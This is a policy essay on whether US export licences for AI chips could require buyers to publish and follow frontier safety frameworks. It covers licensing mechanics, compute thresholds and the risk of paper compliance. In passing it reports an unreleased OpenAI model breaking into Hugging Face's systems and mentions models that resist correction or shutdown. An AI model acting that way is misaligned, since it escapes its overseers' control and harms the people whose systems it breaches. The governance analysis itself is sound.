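# Requiring a published frontier safety framework as a condition of access to AI chips

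## What a frontier safety framework is, and how AI chips are licensed

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its most capable AI models for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of danger. AI chips are the specialised processors that companies use to train and run these models. The United States requires vendors to get a licence before shipping the most powerful chips to many countries. Some proposals would have a government grant large allocations of chips only to companies that publish a framework, test their models for dangerous capabilities and report incidents. Under such a rule, called a framework condition, the government would treat a policy the company wrote itself as evidence of how the company behaves.

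### The parts of a framework

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, is short and fairly typical. Microsoft tracks five capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy, which includes AI research done without people; loss of control, where a model resists correction or shutdown; and manipulation of people at scale.

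For the first three of the five risks it tracks, Microsoft describes four levels: low, medium, high and critical. The step from medium to high is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for added safeguards or a halt. In the weapons category, a model is high-risk if it gives "meaningful uplift" (help beyond what existing tools offer) to an expert with PhD-level training working on a novel threat, or to someone with an ordinary science education working on a known one. Microsoft has not yet set levels for the other two risks, loss of control and manipulation, and writes that it is still researching how to evaluate them.

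Microsoft's staff determine a model's level in two stages. They first screen it with benchmarks for general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, tool use and software engineering, which the company treats as precursors of dangerous ones. They run this screen during and at the end of pre-training (the first and usually largest phase of training), after later refinement, before release, and then at least every six months. A model that performs at the frontier then gets a deeper assessment of the tracked capabilities. This dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model could give serious help with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks. Testers have to try hard to draw out these capabilities, because a weak test makes a model look safer than it is. Microsoft's testers may retrain the model on the task, refine the prompts or connect it to tools, and they should assume that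 an attacker would make a comparable effort.

Such tests vary a good deal. Anthropic measured how much its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model helped novices in trials, how well it automated parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how it scored on a public set of biology questions. This account comes from the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

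If a model's test result is high or critical, Microsoft applies security and deployment safeguards. The security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Microsoft restricts access to the weights, encrypts them and hires outsiders to attempt a break-in. The deployment measures limit what users can do with the model. Microsoft trains it to refuse some requests, monitors for abuse and releases it to trusted users first. Staff then test the model again, and it must rate low or medium. Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot reduce.

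The executive officers in charge of Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the decision. They receive a recommendation arguing that safeguards have brought the risk down to low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that it can be released securely. The same officers judge whether staff tested in good faith. Internal auditors and the board oversee the process, and Microsoft engages outside testers where its own experts think it appropriate, but no outsider has a vote. Microsoft reasonably defends its qualitative thresholds as flexible while the science of testing is young, but an outsider who wanted to check a decision would have to argue with Microsoft over what "meaningful" means. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve frameworks, found more generally that vague commitments make it hard to determine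 whether a company has kept them.

Companies also produce two documents related to a framework. A developer publishes a system card with a particular model to report which tests it ran, what they showed and which safeguards it applied. An incident report is a notice to an authority that a model caused, or nearly caused, serious harm or escaped its limits. Microsoft commits to sending such reports to regulators "as appropriate", while some laws set deadlines. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists a deadline of 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act and deadlines that depend on severity in California and the European Union.

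### From one company's policy to a legal duty

METR proposed frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind had one by August 2024, when METR first compared these documents.

Publishing a safety framework went from a habit of three companies to something like a norm in May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. Under the commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, each signatory agrees to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training; to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable; and to explain how it will keep models below them. Signatories promise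 "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep it below the thresholds. They also promise to assign roles and resources to this work and to be open about how they do it, with an exception for sensitive commercial information. Each was to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The commitments are voluntary, with no penalty and no duty to report incidents to an authority, so a framework condition would need to get its incident-reporting rules from another source.

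The deadline led more companies to publish frameworks. METR's March 2025 edition of its survey lists twelve companies with frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. According to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), more than half of the twelve had announced theirs in 2025. The December edition of METR's survey lists the same twelve companies. In METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, six signatories had still published nothing by December: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Only nine of the twelve companies' frameworks set capability thresholds.

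The last full count of companies with published frameworks is still twelve, as the evidence for 2026 covers fewer firms. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit and a panel of experts grade nine developers, draws on material up to 3 June. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks. The Chinese developers Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had none, and the panel urged Mistral, Europe's leading developer, to publish a full one. About twelve companies is therefore the safest estimate for late 2026.

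The number of framework documents has grown faster than the number of companies publishing them. By November 2026, METR's *Published company policies* listed nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. Some companies now keep two frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match Californian and European rules, while calling the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for California. An official who made access to chips conditional on a company's framework would have to specify which document counts.

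Laws drive much of this. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Microsoft's change log shows that the company revised its framework after California, New York and the EU had settled their rules, and that it matched the scope and update schedule to the new duties. It also added loss of control and manipulation to the risks it tracks, and these are the only two risks for which it has set no levels. The log is good evidence that a legal duty changes the text of a framework, but it doesn't show whether Microsoft now tests or releases models differently.

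### How a chip licence works

In the United States, the company that ships the chips applies for the export licence. This is usually the vendor, but sometimes a server maker or a cloud company sending chips to its own data centre abroad. The company applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The application lists the chips, their number and value, their intended use and the recipient, which is often a data-centre operator.

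The Commerce Department shares each license application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and each may recommend approval, refusal or approval with conditions. When they disagree, the dispute goes up through interagency committees and can reach the President. A 1995 executive order allows 90 days for the whole process, but the count pauses for various reasons, and hard cases take longer.

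A framework requirement would be a condition of the licence. The Commerce Department can set conditions that limit who uses the chips and where they go, forbid resale, and require records or regular reports. Most of these are diversion conditions, meant to keep chips from barred users, whereas a framework condition would govern how AI is developed. This is awkward because a licence binds the company that holds it, while the framework belongs to the developer, the firm that trains the model. US regulations oblige the licence holder to pass the conditions on in writing to the parties they concern. Microsoft trains its models on infrastructure it operates, so it is both recipient and developer, but many other developers rent theirs. A condition meant for them would have to pass from the government that licenses the sale to the vendor, from the vendor to the data-centre operator, and from the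 operator into a rental contract.

A licence normally lasts four years, and Commerce can revise, suspend or revoke it without notice. This threat is strongest while there are chips left to ship, because revocation does not recover chips already in use. The government can still fine or prosecute a company for breaking a condition and refuse its next application.

A rule about large allocations also needs a unit, since chips differ enormously in power. US regulators have used total processing performance (TPP) since October 2023. The formula is

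TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × *b*

where MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Each step counts twice because it is one multiplication and one addition. Multiplying by the bit length keeps the comparison fair, because a chip that works on shorter numbers gets through more of them; where a chip can use several lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that analysts use as a common yardstick, performs about 494.5 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. Dividing another chip's TPP by that number gives its value in H100 equivalents.

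| Nvidia chip | TPP | H100 equivalents | Chips that equal 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | about 66,800 |
| A100 | 4,992 | 0.32 | about 31,700 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 1 | 10,000 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 | about 4,400 |

The measure is rough. It ignores memory, so Nvidia's H200 scores the same as the H100, although the H200's larger and faster memory makes it better at running big models. Still, it connects an allocation to the models a framework covers. At their theoretical peak on 16-bit numbers, 10,000 H100s would need about 117 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which California counts a model as a frontier model. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of the peak.

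### Real practice and paper compliance

A framework produces real practice when it changes a company's decisions about training, release, security or staffing. Paper compliance means that a company has the required documents but makes the same decisions it would have made without them.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). In August 2026, preliminary tests of Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI temporarily paused the planned work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

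If OpenAI had run the same tests and published the same statement, but its engineers had carried on as scheduled because a manager judged the existing controls good enough, that would have been paper compliance. Someone who read only the documents might not have noticed the difference.

The Astra pause is a strong candidate for real practice, but it is hard to prove from outside that OpenAI paused because of its framework, as the definition requires. In July another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI might have tightened its security that summer even without a framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company said its new measures were not solely a response to the breach, which suggests that they were partly one. OpenAI was also rewriting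 the framework just as its models approached the thresholds in it.

Other assessments of the companies' record are more critical. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to company policies and breaches of them, argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with shipping a model. Bengio and colleagues cite research which found that companies kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly and did worst on securing model weights, one of the main safeguards in a framework.

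A government thinking of attaching a framework condition to its chip licences therefore needs to know whether the condition would change what firms do or only what they publish, and how the exporter could tell which.

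## What the condition would require, and what chip rules require now

The most detailed proposals make access to chips depend on the conduct of governments rather than firms. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) suggests that the United States and its democratic allies form a club of states, loosely inspired by the nuclear non-proliferation system. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and coordinate export controls so that outsiders could not undercut them.

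Under the regulation O'Keefe envisions, developers would test each model for dangerous capabilities before deployment. Only models that had them would be regulated, with clear rules on whether and how they could be released. Member governments would identify developers by watching which companies use the most cloud computing. A central body would write the standards, and each member would put them into its own law. The body's inspectors, other members and the intelligence services of the strongest states would look for lapses. A state that fell short could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

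The chip sanction would therefore affect a firm only through its government. Developers in an expelled state would lose their supply however careful they were, and a careless developer in a member state would keep its supply until its government acted. O'Keefe accepts this because he doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. He also concedes that the scheme probably works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith, and that neither assumption may hold. Under the "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which has the same structure, states that stay out would lose access to the most advanced chips.

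Proposals aimed at firms are less detailed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an export regime in which governments would limit which companies and countries can buy advanced chips, and how many, based partly on safety. A company that broke the rules could face fines and lose its export privileges. A regulator would still have to work out what a company must do to count as safe.

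*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) comes closer, with a "safety-conditioned export framework" that would build on the validated end-user programme. Since 2007 the United States has used this programme to let pre-approved foreign companies receive certain goods without a separate licence for each shipment, if they accept monitoring and make commitments about use. The new version would need institutions that can attack models to find weaknesses, audit the records that chips keep, and assess whether deployed models stay within certified limits. No company could pass those checks with a document alone. A separate paper, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), recommends a treaty and calls for incident-reporting procedures and customer identity checks by cloud providers.

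A framework condition would combine these parts at the level of the firm. Its drafters would still have to choose the amount of processing power above which it applies, decide whether the duties fall on the buyer or the buyer's tenant, and find officials able to judge a test.

### Why advocates reach for chips

Chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to withhold because, unlike algorithms and data, they are physical objects that somebody has to ship. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) combines this with the claim that computing power is the dominant driver of AI performance, and concludes that governments should treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium.

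The chip supply is also concentrated. According to O'Keefe's 2024 figures, the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes 90% of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography tools needed to make them.

Officials in Washington evidently think that access is worth a great deal. In 2026 Alper and Nellis of Reuters described a draft rule under which foreign countries might have to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees to obtain 200,000 chips or more. In theory, 200,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six days. The draft is decent evidence that the leverage exists, but it also shows that safety requirements would compete with other demands. Buyers will accept only so many demands, and investment in American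 data centres is easier to announce than a better testing programme.

The uranium comparison supports denying chips to a buyer better than it supports influencing how a buyer behaves. O'Keefe calls the analogy imperfect because AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Even denial is difficult. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), American controls depend on officials being able to check how a buyer uses chips after the sale, spot diversion through third countries and block access through the cloud, but the controls provide none of these abilities. An exporter that struggles to find out where a chip is will struggle more to find out how carefully somebody tested a model that the chip helped to train.

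### What American rules ask of buyers

Since 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has asked chip buyers many questions about ownership, security, location and customers. It has not asked a buyer to publish a safety framework or to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

In October 2024, BIS opened its validated end-user programme to foreign data centres, in the rule that came closest to covering their tenants. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) required an operator to list its current and potential customers, explain how much computing each end use needed, and agree to on-site reviews. After approval, the operator had to report twice a year on its chips, its use of computing power and its current customers. BIS and other agencies would also consider whether the host government had given assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the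 technology. BIS would have known who the tenants were and roughly what they were doing, which is most of what an exporter would need to find the developers among them. But it wanted the information to prevent misuse and diversion, and did not ask how the tenants tested their models.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule and issued in January 2025, was far more ambitious. It introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and, for the first time, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries could mostly avoid the requirement by certifying that they met certain terms. The strict rules for China and other countries under an American arms embargo stayed in place. Other countries faced national quotas, with larger amounts for data centres that won validated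 status.

BIS wrote that buyers who met "robust security and safety standards" would be able to obtain chips in large quantities. The standards, set out in BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, are nearly all about security. An operator had to protect its site to a federal standard, have an accredited outsider certify this every year, vet staff, report its chips twice a year and rid its supply chain of advanced Chinese chips. It could not train the most advanced models outside the partner countries without permission, or rent out capacity for such training to companies based elsewhere. These training limits are as close as an American chip rule has come to governing AI development, and they covered where the training happened and for whom. Safety came up in the preamble, where BIS hoped that slower diffusion would give developers time to work out safeguards.

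One clause went beyond security. It required an operator to have "a credible plan to or demonstrated track record of respecting human rights" and to ensure that nobody used its chips for repression. BIS was willing, at least in its written rules, to make access to chips depend on conduct unrelated to diversion. But an operator with no track record could meet the human rights requirement with just a credible plan, and a framework condition would need to avoid that weakness.

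The Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the protests at the time from industry and from American partners and allies.

In January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China and began to review applications case by case. The exporter must certify, among other things, that American customers will face no delays and that shipments to China will not exceed half of those to the United States. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks, and list any remote users based in China or seven other named jurisdictions. If the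 buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, interprets this as a willingness to trade strict exclusion for managed access. A framework condition would fit managed access. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek still had no frameworks that June, so requiring frameworks as a condition of sales to China could have addressed a real gap. BIS instead set conditions on supply, security and military use.

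The rules already contain a hardware version of each part of a framework condition:

| Part of a framework condition | Nearest equivalent in the rules | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Security and human-rights plans (Diffusion Rule) | How the operator runs its data centre |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Test by an independent American laboratory (January 2026 rule) | Whether the chips are as slow as the exporter claims |
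| Incident report | Notice to BIS within 30 days (Diffusion Rule) | Theft, loss or tampering in transit |

The laboratory test is the most instructive of these. The laboratory must have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee, and BIS can withdraw its approval at any time. Its job is easier than judging a safety framework, because it can measure a chip's speed and memory against a stated number, and nobody has an equally firm number for "meaningful uplift" to a weapons maker.

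### The November 2026 rule

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent them in a data centre abroad, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts such rentals and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. BIS now also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports monthly.

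The restriction on renting applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives a company based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. This is about 758 H100s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives a similar figure of about 750, which it credits to TechCrunch. At their theoretical peak, those chips would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold is far below what a developer needs to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. The threshold makes sense for keeping computing power from particular companies, but a framework condition that used it would cover many firms that train nothing dangerous.

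BIS expects the supplier to find out how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them, and to keep records of this. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the National Law Review (2026) describes this as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before the sale, so the supplier could look for the answer elsewhere and go ahead. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives a stricter reading, in which the supplier is presumed from the start to know that the sale would be a violation. Under either reading, the sale would at least be delayed.

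A framework condition could use the same approach and treat a developer that withheld its test results as not having run the tests. This would work less well for tests than for ownership, because a supplier can often check ownership in company registers, while a complete and truthful test report can still describe a weak test.

BIS also requires authorisation if a data centre starts serving a restricted company above the threshold after the chips arrive, because it treats the change as a new transfer. Whoever holds the chips must get the authorisation, even if they had no part in importing them.

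### A data centre with three tenants

Because many developers rent their chips, a framework condition has to apply to more than the company that takes delivery. Suppose a Malaysian-owned operator in Malaysia orders 20,000 H100s, totaling about 316 million TPP, and rents all of them to three tenants.

| Tenant | Chips rented | TPP | Under the November 2026 rule | Under a framework condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
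| Canadian developer training a frontier model | 12,000 | 190 million | No restricted owner, so no further licence on its account | The main target |
| Chinese-owned carmaker running a model that another company trained | 1,000 | 16 million | Above 12 million, so serving it requires a licence | Nothing to evaluate |
| Reseller that sublets to many customers | 7,000 | 111 million | The supplier must ask about the companies behind the reseller | Depends on what the subtenants do |

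The vendor needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia. If the exporter required only "the recipient" to publish a framework, the operator could write one quickly. It trains no models, so it would have nothing to test, no capability threshold to cross and no model incidents of its own to report. The operator would comply, but the requirement would not restrict the Canadian developer using its data centre.

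For the condition to apply to the developer, the exporter would have to bar the operator from providing more than a set amount of computing power for training to any customer without a framework. If the threshold were 158 million TPP, or 10,000 H100s, the condition would cover the Canadian developer but not the carmaker. The operator would then need a clause in its rental contract requiring the developer to send its framework, test results and incident reports to the exporter. The developer should send the results directly, because it is unlikely to show the operator how its unreleased model performs on weapons tests, and the operator would not know how to interpret them.

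The reseller is a harder case because its 7,000 chips are below the threshold, but a developer could rent all of them and another 7,000 from a data centre in Thailand. The exporter would have to apply the condition to every sublease and add up each developer's chips across providers. BIS already adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share work as a single unit. But two unrelated providers cannot see each other's contracts, so the exporter would need customer lists from both, much like those in the October 2024 programme. BIS has removed that programme's data-centre authorisation along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule, according to the National Law Review, although the general validated end-user programme remains.

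Timing is another problem. The Canadian developer might finish training in four months, move the weights to servers in Toronto and decide there whether the model is safe to release. By then the operator could no longer enforce the condition. It would have to apply to the model for as long as the developer uses it, as the January rule's clause on weights does to a limited extent. It would also need a clause on changes of use, in case the carmaker began training its own models.

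Finally, the exporter needs a remedy when a tenant breaks its promise. It can refuse to sell the operator more chips, but that punishes the wrong company unless the operator had the power to act. The contract must therefore let the operator suspend the tenant. The operator will not want to suspend a tenant that rents 60% of its chips, and the tenant can probably rent chips from another operator.

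The legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. A bill to extend its powers to remote access has not become law, and WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the November rule. A condition on a licence to ship physical chips would probably have a firmer legal basis than a direct rule for tenants, but it would apply only where the shipment needs a licence.

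### Developers who need no licence

Many shipments don't need an export licence. A company that buys chips in the United States and uses them there exports nothing, so a licence condition wouldn't apply. Nine of the twelve companies with published frameworks are American or belong to American groups. O'Keefe would cover such firms by requiring every member state, including the United States, to regulate at home. A framework condition on exports would leave regulation of their domestic chip use to laws such as California's.

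American developers build abroad, and BIS argued in 2025 that they might need large clusters outside the United States to keep their lead. But in the five newly controlled countries, BIS exempts recipients headquartered in the United States from the licence requirement. Now that the worldwide requirement is gone, a data centre in France that serves only French tenants normally needs no licence either. The condition would not apply to most of today's frontier developers. It would apply most directly to foreign companies that both train models and receive chips in controlled countries, such as G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

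This also lets tenants avoid the condition easily. The Canadian developer could rent the same American chips in France or Ohio without it. An exporting country could prevent this by restoring something like the worldwide licence requirement, but BIS dropped that policy in 2025 and rescinded it in November 2026.

### Would buyers turn to other suppliers?

Critics of chip controls fear that buyers who dislike American terms will turn to other suppliers, reducing Washington's influence and increasing those suppliers' revenue. Some supporters of controls partly agree. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for technology that would verify the location of exported chips, says that broad restrictions "drive demand for Chinese alternatives". O'Keefe writes that if China builds an independent chip industry, his scheme would be seriously weakened unless China joined it.

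Buyers have few realistic alternatives, because American jurisdiction extends well beyond American companies. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can control an advanced chip made abroad if the chip, or the plant that made it, depends on certain American technology. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) extended that rule to every destination in the world, and BIS kept the extension when it rescinded most of the rest. A buyer who switches from Nvidia to another designer that uses the same foundries may therefore still be subject to an American condition. To avoid it, the buyer would need chips from a supply chain that uses no American technology or ignores American law, which in practice mostly means a Chinese one.

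Most of the available evidence on the quality and supply of Chinese chips is indirect. Chinese companies have the best access to these chips, yet they were renting American ones abroad on a scale that led BIS to write a rule against it. This suggests that domestic chips were then not good enough, plentiful enough or cheap enough to meet their needs. It is weaker evidence about 2028, when Chinese manufacturers may be able to supply more. BIS already accounts for foreign alternatives in its licensing policy for certain chip exports, reviewing an application case by case when a foreign-made product outside the controls does the same job. When it announced the November rule, BIS (2026) also said that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes.

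The risk also depends on how much the condition demands. A company that already has a framework could easily send it to an exporter, and would be unlikely to rebuild its software around unfamiliar chips to avoid doing so. Delaying a release or letting officials inspect its tests would be a much greater burden. The more a condition pushes a developer to change its decisions, the more reason the developer has to buy or rent chips elsewhere, and the proposal depends partly on that trade-off.

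## Why a condition might produce practice or only documents

A developer that dislikes the terms of a framework condition can accept them and comply only on paper, which is easier than changing suppliers. Research on schools, factories and governments in similar positions suggests when this is likely to happen.

### Formal structure and daily work

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguish an organisation's formal structure, meaning its offices, programmes, goals and written policies, from its daily work. They argue that many organisations adopt formal structures because laws, courts, professions and public opinion treat them as part of a proper organisation, rather than to coordinate work, as earlier theorists assumed. Having the expected structure brings legitimacy, resources and better odds of survival, whether or not the work improves. For example, a No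 Smoking sign protects a firm from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Similarly, an economic forecast that perhaps nobody reads or believes reassures investors, and if the plan fails, managers can cite the forecast to show they were prudent.

Staff who try to work by the formal structure run into trouble, because general rules fit particular cases badly and outsiders often favour rules that contradict each other. Close checks would only document the mismatch between the rules and the work. Organisations therefore let the work diverge from the structure, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers keep goals vague, leave judgement to professionals and avoid collecting data on results. Nobody has to lie, because people inside and outside the organisation assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

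Formal policies are most likely to be decoupled from practice where outsiders cannot easily judge what an organisation produces. Meyer and Rowan contrast car makers, whose customers can inspect each car, with schools and research units. Frontier developers resemble both, because customers can quickly tell whether a model writes good code but not whether it would help someone build a weapon. By this reasoning, a framework condition would lead companies to publish similar documents while their testing and release decisions continued to vary widely.

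Meyer and Rowan also argue that outsiders such as accrediting bodies, trustees and government agencies avoid inspecting. They tend to accept credentials at face value, because a settled category such as "accredited" is more stable and certain than the results of an inspection. An exporter could easily do the same, since an official who has approved a chip shipment gains little from discovering that the buyer ignores its own framework.

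The paper is theoretical. It contains propositions and suggested tests but no original data, and many of its examples are schools and hospitals, which rarely close for poor results. It is more useful as a guide to what an exporter should worry about than as evidence of how often decoupling occurs.

### Rules that make firms write their own plans

Regulators usually prescribe a technology or set a result that firms must achieve. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) analyses a third approach, in which regulators require firms to study their own risks and write their own plans. American meat processors, for example, must identify the points where food could become contaminated, set a limit for each, and record how they keep to it.

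Coglianese and Lazer find the strongest case for this approach where results are costly to measure and firms differ too much, or change too quickly, for one technical rule to suit them. Frontier AI fits reasonably well. The harms that frameworks address are rare and severe, so an exporter cannot measure results by waiting for harms to occur. Only about a dozen companies have frameworks, but their methods change within months, too quickly for one technical rule. Letting companies write their own frameworks is therefore defensible, but the same conditions make it hard for an official to recognise good management.

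Their model of the firm's decision has two stages. The firm first decides whether to plan, which costs *Cp*. It does not yet know *M*, its net gain or loss from carrying out the plan, so it relies on the expected value, *E(M)*. After planning, it learns *M* and decides whether to go ahead. Without penalties, it plans only if *E(M)* is greater than *Cp*, and carries out the plan only if *M* is positive. The regulator can penalize the firm for not planning and, separately, for planning without following through. This gives four cases, shown here with hypothetical AI examples.

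| Does planning pay? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the regulator must enforce | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | Protecting trade secrets |
| No | Yes | Planning | Finding a cheap misuse filter that the company would not have looked for |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan, with the planning open to inspection | Testing hacking skills in order to sell a security tool, then having to restrict the model |
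| No | No | Both | Testing for help with weapons, then delaying a release |

Coglianese and Lazer think the last case is probably the most common. If so, an exporter that checked only whether a company had a framework and had run its tests would see real practice mainly where acting on the results was in the company's interest anyway. Such a check can still be useful. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but does not require them to follow the plans, and about 80% of the plants in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the planned projects. But these were self-reports, and state guidance told plants to look for reductions that made economic sense.

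Enforcing only the second stage can backfire. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a firm sees a 10% chance that a planning study will uncover a saving of $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so a study that costs less than that is worthwhile. If there is also a 10% chance that the study will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million on it, the expected result becomes a loss of $100,000 and the firm does no study. For an AI developer, the equivalent study is a dangerous-capability evaluation. If a bad result leads to expensive duties, the company has a reason to test half-heartedly, and the exporter would receive a reassuring report. The exporter therefore has to check how a company tests as well as what it does with the results.

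An exporter also has to decide how detailed its requirements should be. Massachusetts asks for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to identify options, while the Environmental Protection Agency lists eight situations that a chemical plant's operating instructions must cover. Vague wording gives inspectors little to enforce, but detailed wording removes the flexibility that justified letting firms write the plans. Some regulators combine general binding rules with detailed non-binding guidance, and an exporter could do the same for terms such as Microsoft's "meaningful uplift".

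Approving frameworks in advance would also be more practical for chips than for most industries. Coglianese and Lazer warn that advance approval becomes too expensive when a regulator oversees many sites, but the exporting government would have few developers to consider and already reviews each licence application. It would still need to inspect developers after approving their frameworks.

### Reforms adopted for funders

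An exporter that offers chips in return for reform resembles an aid donor as much as a factory inspector. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes how governments that depend on donors adopt the outward forms of successful institutions without their function, which it calls isomorphic mimicry. In the Solomon Islands, a foreign assistance mission paid for a modern courthouse and jail. Officials used the courthouse twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

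The gap between rules and practice also appears in ratings. On a standard assessment of public finances, Mozambique averaged a B for changes to its formal rules and a C for putting them into practice. In Uganda, according to ESID, a research centre at the University of Manchester, anti-corruption laws scored 98% on an international scale and their implementation scored 51%. *Overcoming the Limits of Institutional Reform in Uganda* describes the same pattern in the civil service, procurement and tax collection. Passing a law is quicker than changing how thousands of officials work, so some gap is normal, and the scores alone do not prove that anyone adopted the laws for show.

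Pritchett and colleagues partly blame donors, who find it easier to report money spent, training sessions held and reforms enacted than to show that anything works better. *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2012) adds that resources that arrive without proven improvement weaken the pressure to improve. Similarly, a developer could adapt another company's framework, publish it and receive its whole chip allocation, after which it would gain nothing more from the exporter by testing its models well.

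Pritchett and colleagues argue that paper compliance can also arise without bad incentives, through what they call premature load bearing, which means asking a young organisation to do too much too soon. A new developer with four safety staff might sincerely want to meet a standard written for Google DeepMind but lack the skills to do more than copy the text, and threatening to withhold its chips would not give it those skills.

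A condition can produce more than mimicry. Yanguas (2017), in *Varieties of state-building in Africa*, found that Uganda's rulers introduced highly visible reforms to secure donor funds as long as the reforms did not threaten their power, whereas Rwanda's government protected reforms that it wanted for its own legitimacy. Applied to AI, this suggests that companies whose leaders already believe in their frameworks will follow them, and that others will adopt only the parts that do not threaten the business. The comparison is limited because companies face competition that governments do not, though competition rewards safety only as far as customers can see it.

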